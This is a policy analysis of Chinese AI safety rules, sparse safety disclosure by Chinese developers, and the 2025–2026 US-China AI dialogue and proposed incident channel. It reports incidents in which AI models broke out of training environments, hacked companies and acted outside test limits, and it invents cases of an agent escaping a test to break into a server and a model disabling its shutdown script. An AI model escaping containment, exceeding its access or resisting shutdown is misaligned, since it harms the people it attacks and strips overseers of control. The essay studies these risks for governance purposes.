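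According to Huxiu's Chinese summary of the report, DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6% on a test of virology knowledge, compared with a human average of 22.6%. The score measures knowledge, but doesn't show whether the model would refuse a dangerous request or how much its help would achieve in a laboratory.

Remler's absolute standard makes sense for national security, because a capable weapon is dangerous even if a rival has a better one. It is less useful for judging the effect of Chinese law. A virology score above the human average would be just as worrying in an American model, and only a comparison between the two models could show whether the rules made a difference. Remler accepts that some of the risks come with any capable system that lacks adequate safeguards, though he attributes the most serious ones to China's political system.

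His claim that Chinese models become more ideologically aligned with every release is also hard to check against CAISI's figures, because the set of questions changed in between.

### What the developers publish

Chinese companies publish little about safety testing. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), it found published safety results for 31 of them, nine of which had results available at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models.

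The companies may have tested many of these models privately. They must submit test results to the CAC when they file a service, but the CAC doesn't publish the results. The count also gives a small model from 2021 the same weight as a flagship from 2026. A similar count for American and European companies would make the 3.6% figure easier to interpret.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for strong action on catastrophic AI risk, compares companies across countries. Outside reviewers grade each company on 37 indicators, mainly using public documents, with a survey to fill the gaps. This method favors companies that disclose more, so one that tests carefully but publishes nothing would score badly. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the latest survey, but neither did xAI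 or the French company Mistral.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists five companies, all American, that had published or updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. The timing suggests that legal requirements can prompt companies to publish, though American companies had also issued such frameworks voluntarily.

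Some Chinese developers are becoming more open. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) noted in December that Zhipu (now Z.ai) had shared more about how it assesses risk. DeepSeek went further by commissioning an outside assessment of its August model, though the results appeared only in late November.

### Explanations other than the law

Liu and colleagues made the most direct comparison between political caution and other kinds of caution. They matched 58 harmful political requests with 58 other harmful requests of similar severity, and tested the four Chinese and four American models on all of them. The gap in refusals between the two groups of models was 18 points wider on the political requests, as the rules would suggest. But when they reassigned the labels "Chinese" and "American" in every possible way, about a quarter of the assignments produced a difference at least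 as large. The difference also disappeared when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini. There is strong evidence that Chinese models are unusually strict about politics *in China*, but not that they neglect other harms by comparison.

A lack of resources could explain why some safeguards against misuse are weak. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations at Shanghai's AI conference, relays the argument that American chip controls leave Chinese laboratories with less computing power for safety testing. The people who made this argument also wanted Washington to lift restrictions, so they had a reason to stress it. It is still plausible, because testing a model on a few thousand political questions takes far fewer resources than finding out whether it can help design a pathogen.

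Asia Society also found that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a research goal. This supports the legal explanation, since companies that test mainly to comply have little reason to test for dangers the rules leave out. But DeepSeek's safeguards improved substantially between its April and August models while the required tests stayed the same, so something else must have contributed, perhaps customers' demands, foreign scrutiny or the company's own concern.

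Open release and commercial pressure could matter as well. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Possible cause of weak safeguards | Useful comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of computing power | Chinese laboratories with different resources but similar models | The better-equipped laboratories have stronger safeguards |
| Open release | Open-weight models of similar ability from China, the United States and Europe | All are similarly weak, wherever they come from |
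| Commercial pressure | Hurried and unhurried releases by the same company | The hurried releases are weaker |
| Gaps in the law | Chinese models before and after a new compulsory test | Safeguards improve after the test begins |

A researcher could study political refusals by comparing a Chinese company's service in mainland China with its service abroad, provided both run the same model. If only the mainland service refused, the company would probably be adding the restriction to comply with Chinese rules. If both refused, the restriction might come from the model itself, through its training data or deliberate tuning.

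The before-and-after comparison would be most informative for catastrophic risk, especially with a control group. Suppose TC260 added a bank of questions on biological weapons to its standard. Researchers could test Chinese models that must go through filing, and foreign open-weight models of similar ability that do not, before and after the change. Better refusals in both groups would point to progress across the industry. If only the Chinese models improved, that would be good evidence that their developers had neglected the subject because nobody required them to test for it.

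## 2025 to November 2026: talks with Western governments

Western governments were less united on AI risk in 2025 than they had been at Bletchley, and some began to drop the terms they had used in 2023. France left "safety" out of the title of its February meeting in Paris, the AI Action Summit. China's vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, attended as Xi's special representative, and China joined about 60 countries in signing a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain did not sign. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The British government complained that the statement was unclear about global governance and did too little on national security.

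In Seoul, nine months before the Paris statement, Britain and the United States joined a specific statement on frontier models, but China did not. China signed the broader Paris statement, but Britain found it too vague to sign.

A few days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. A Chinese translator could have kept the old name, because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". In June, the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

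Britain and China held their first dialogue on AI in May 2025, despite their different choices in Paris. The EU had explained its planned AI legislation to China at a digital dialogue in Beijing in September 2023. That meeting also covered online platforms, industrial data and the safety of products sold online.

### China's proposals of July 2025

China put forward its own plans at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes a Global AI Governance Action Plan with 13 proposals. Several would suit a Western safety institute, including emergency response, shared platforms for mutually recognised safety tests, a global framework for sharing threat information, and safety guidelines for open-source communities.

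The plan favours the United Nations as the centre of AI governance. The conference, not the central government, issued it, and Concordia AI found no public indication of which ministries would carry it out.

At the opening ceremony, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation, tentatively based in Shanghai. This became the World AI Cooperation Organization, which TC260 later mentioned in Framework 3.0. Official media listed three goals for it: cooperating on innovation, narrowing the AI gap between rich and poor countries, and coordinating governance. Only the third has much to do with dangerous models. At a meeting with more than 30 countries and international organisations, a vice-minister of foreign affairs invited governments to help design the new body.

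Chinese officials sometimes chose to use the Western term "frontier AI". At the same conference, Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre under the planning ministry, called for international work on frontier AI safety research, standards and policy. The head of the industry ministry's think tank warned that people could misuse advanced AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Chinese and foreign institutions, including Tsinghua, the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford, also held a closed workshop on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. Fourteen months later, the American and Chinese governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents, but no public evidence links the agreement to the workshop.

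### Beijing, May 2026

The American and Chinese governments had not held a second round of the Geneva talks by the time Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Fudan University's commentary *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes the dialogue as stalled since early 2025.

American officials talked about AI during the visit, but the White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), does not mention it. The fact sheet covers Boeing aircraft, beef, poultry and rare earths. On the flight home, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails".

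The Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed on 19 May that the Chinese and U.S. leaders had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry's spokesperson spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance, and did not single out any class of model.

Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, gave the most detailed American account. A Fudan University commentary identifies him as the US representative for the planned dialogue. He told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices so that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". According to the commentary, this focus lets the two governments discuss a threat they share, such as criminals attacking the financial system, while avoiding their military rivalry.

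Bessent also mixed the categories. In an earlier interview he had described recent progress as "a step change in the power of one large language model". His term was close to *da moxing*, but his argument was about frontier AI, since his concern was how capable the newest models had become.

He said that the United States could discuss AI with China because the United States was ahead, and that it would put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" on AI models and spread them around the world. China was unlikely to accept that as a neutral description of safety.

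### New York and Washington, September 2026

The press still used the word "frontier" for the subject that summer. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), citing Reuters, said the talks would cover the risks of the two countries' increasingly powerful frontier models. Asia Times (2026) expected those risks and the protection of intellectual property to lead the agenda. It also reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race.

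A series of accidents involving American and Chinese models then made the subject more urgent. According to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026), a swarm of OpenAI models broke out of its training environment in July and hacked both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open models. Anthropic found that its models had compromised three organisations. Google's Gemini and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, also acted outside the limits of safety tests.

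On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation, that is, training a model on another model's outputs. China called the charge groundless. Bessent still met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. He announced afterwards that the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

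Xi and Trump discussed AI at the White House four days later. In the Chinese account, which the Russian state agency Sputnik carried, Xi said the two countries should each develop their strengths and not be on guard against one another. He wanted them to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, work together to prevent its misuse, and keep it under human control. Trump replied that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking.

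The two governments then published separate lists of results. The American list is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its text on AI. The Chinese list is Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

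| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
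| Choice of term | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No mention |

Apart from the name of the technology, the two passages are nearly identical, which suggests that officials agreed on most of the wording before publishing it separately. Neither passage uses "frontier", "generative AI" or "large model", and neither does the rest of the Chinese list. Xinhua's Chinese version uses the ordinary term *rengong zhineng* (人工智能), "artificial intelligence", for both the dialogue and the incidents.

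Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI as a whole because, according to The Korea Times, he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people. Sputnik translated Trump's term as *chaoji zhineng* (超级智能), literally "super intelligence". A Chinese official who read that in the researchers' sense could conclude that the new channel covered only systems that did not yet exist.

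It is unclear whether Xi accepted the term. The claim that he did appears only in the American text, and the Chinese government kept writing "AI" in September and November. The Chinese negotiators may have agreed only that the Americans could use the term in their own documents, or the White House may have overstated a polite conversation. Either way, the two governments announced the same dialogue and channel on the same weekend.

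The White House also set limits on what the talks could become. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected "a globalist scheme of control" for AI (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). China's action plan of the year before had called for broadly that kind of global governance, centred on the United Nations.

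CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. The analysts it cited still valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies in Shenzhen. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) described a warm meeting amid new friction over American restrictions on AI chips.

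The meeting added little on AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account, reports Xi saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". It attributes no remarks on AI to Trump. The leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. They also met Vladimir Putin, and the announced results of that meeting concerned energy and nuclear risks, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026).

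Xinhua does not name the new AI dialogue, mention the channel for incidents, or say whether officials had held the exchange due that month. The Korea Times had interpreted the September promise as referring to the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. If that is correct, the exchange produced very little in public. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### Did different categories make the two sides talk past each other?

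China regulates generative AI services at home, while American officials worry mostly about the most capable models. None of the people who have spoken publicly about the 2026 talks blame a misunderstanding arising from this difference, though one would be natural.

Commentators blame things other than terminology. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Lim and Kok that China sees America's "zero sum" attitude to the AI race as the main problem. The German Marshall Fund lists differences in priorities, politics and business models. This is fairly weak evidence that terminology wasn't an obstacle, because negotiators seldom publish their arguments over definitions, and an American official had said before Geneva that defining risk and safety was the focus. Still, if terminology had been blocking the talks, somebody would probably have complained by now.

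The two sides also name many of the same dangers. Unofficial talks between experts and former officials, known as Track II, have run alongside the official ones for years. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, who has taken part for seven years, discusses shared concerns about AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological risks. A text on Tsinghua University's website covers both, warning that a rival could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation and that small groups might gain abilities once limited to advanced state laboratories.

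The American and Chinese governments have not tried to write a rule together, so their categories for AI models have had little chance to conflict. They need a shared category only if they write a joint rule. They can agree without one that they don't want a terrorist to make a pathogen with a model's help.

### Did a vague word make agreement easier?

The case that vagueness helped is stronger. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, describes the result of the May summit as "a mutually useful ambiguity". Both governments promised "strategic stability" but meant different things by it. Liu was writing about the relationship in general, but the term "AI" is ambiguous in a similar way. A Chinese official can take it to include deepfakes and political rumours, while an American can take it to mean OpenAI's next model.

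Using "frontier" instead of "AI" in a joint text would have raised the question of whose models qualify, and might have forced the two governments to argue about it. Bessent said in May that the Chinese were "substantially behind". Fudan University responded by citing Stanford's AI Index, which found that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% on one popular benchmark in March 2026. No participant has said that "frontier" was left out to avoid this argument.

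However, vagueness can't have been enough by itself to produce agreement. The Geneva talks of 2024 also dealt with "AI" in general and produced none, and in Paris a vague text put Britain off. In September 2026 the two governments used different terms, one writing "SI" and the other "AI", but neither defined its term and they were free to publish separate texts. A joint communiqué would have needed one name for the technology, and Trump's preference could then have become an obstacle.

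So something else must have changed after 2024. The accidents of July and August may explain the incident channel, which the United States proposed in September, but they can't explain the dialogue itself, which the leaders had agreed to in May. Trump and Xi also met three times in 2026 and wanted each meeting to produce results. AI had become part of the trade negotiations, which gave Bessent and He regular occasions to discuss it.

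### Chips, rivalry and global rules

Disputes over power and technology limit these talks much more than differences in vocabulary do. Chips are the clearest example. A Fudan University commentary calls them the most practical and most easily verified test of both sides' sincerity in the AI dialogue. Around the May summit, the US Commerce Department had reportedly approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to about ten Chinese companies, up to 75,000 each. Nvidia had delivered none by the time the commentary appeared.

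The American conditions on H200 sales included a share of the revenue for the US government and a stop in the United States for testing, which made China worry about tampering and hidden backdoors. The two governments disagreed about who should control the chip's sale and whether China could depend on it, not about what the chip was.

The term "distillation" raises a similar problem. American agencies call the practice a malicious campaign, and China rejects the accusation. A shared glossary could easily settle the term's technical meaning, but the companies would still disagree about who may train on whose outputs.

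China wants the United Nations to have a role in setting global rules and is promoting its own international organisation, while Kratsios rules out anything that resembles global governance. A dialogue between the two governments that cannot make rules is almost the only form of talks compatible with both positions. This disagreement also explains why China's proposals for shared safety tests and a global framework on threats have not become part of its talks with the United States, although the incident channel serves a related purpose.

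Rivalry does not explain everything, since the two governments reached the September agreement less than three weeks after the distillation charge. They also made a precise tariff deal, covering $30 billion of goods in each direction, while fighting over technology. The AI item has no comparable numbers or deadlines beyond the date of the next exchange. Chen told Ng in November that farm trade was easier to advance than AI and export controls, and that the two sides might prefer to start with something easy.

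So how much the two governments were willing to promise depended mostly on their rivalry, and loose wording made a small promise easier to announce. The differences between the terms "frontier AI", "large models" and "generative AI services" seem to have had little effect so far, but that could change if officials try to make the incident channel work.

### What an incident channel has to define

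Neither government has explained what counts as an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that the kind of notice each side would give the other is also unclear. Bessent's proposal in New York covered incidents that could threaten national security, but the published texts do not include this condition.

To show how much the choice of category matters, the table below applies three possible definitions to four invented cases. The first definition follows Bessent's proposal. The other two follow the reasoning behind frontier policy and China's Interim Measures, and neither government has suggested them for the channel.

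| Case | Threat to national security | Caused by a frontier model | Harmful content from a public service |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American company's most advanced agent escapes a test and breaks into a Chinese server | Depends on the server | Inside | Outside |
| Criminals download a mid-range Chinese model and use it to attack American hospitals | Probably inside | Outside | Outside |
| A popular video app's AI tool produces a fake bank collapse, and customers panic | Inside if the panic is serious | Outside, if the tool is ordinary | Inside |
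| A highly capable unreleased model disables its shutdown script before engineers stop it | Unclear, as nobody has suffered harm | Inside | Outside |

No single definition covers all four cases. A government that thinks mainly about frontier models might never report the fake bank collapse, and one that thinks mainly about content might not see the failed shutdown as an incident at all. The two countries could then misunderstand each other, each accusing the other of hiding something when both had followed their own idea of what the channel was for.

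Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua, told Lim and Kok that the mechanism could work without strategic trust, because it only requires both sides to accept that they are vulnerable. He wants designated contact points, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures. In practice, officials would have to settle at least these questions:

- Who sends a message and who receives it? Bessent and He lead on trade, but a cyberattack by an AI agent would probably reach security agencies first.
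- How bad does an incident have to be, and do near misses count?
- How soon must a government report, and may it do so while the cause is still uncertain?
- What information must it give about the model, the damage and the measures it has taken?
- Does the other side have to reply?

Lim and Kok recall that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told them that a notification system would be easy to set up, but that it was unclear whether the two governments would use it well.

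The governments also depend on companies for information, and Lim and Kok identify the absence of the private sector as a gap in the plan. Because the Interim Measures exempt unreleased models, they do not require a Chinese laboratory to report that one has resisted shutdown. Beijing would need some other legal basis for demanding such a report, and if it never received one, it would have no warning to pass on. Washington may have a similar problem, because the American system for reviewing models before release is nominally voluntary, according to the German Marshall Fund.

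A government might not believe even a prompt and accurate message. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, for example, Washington might truthfully report that no human ordered the attack, but it would have every reason to say the same if it had ordered it. Records of the agent's instructions and actions could help prove the claim, but they might also show a rival how the model works and which weaknesses the agent found.
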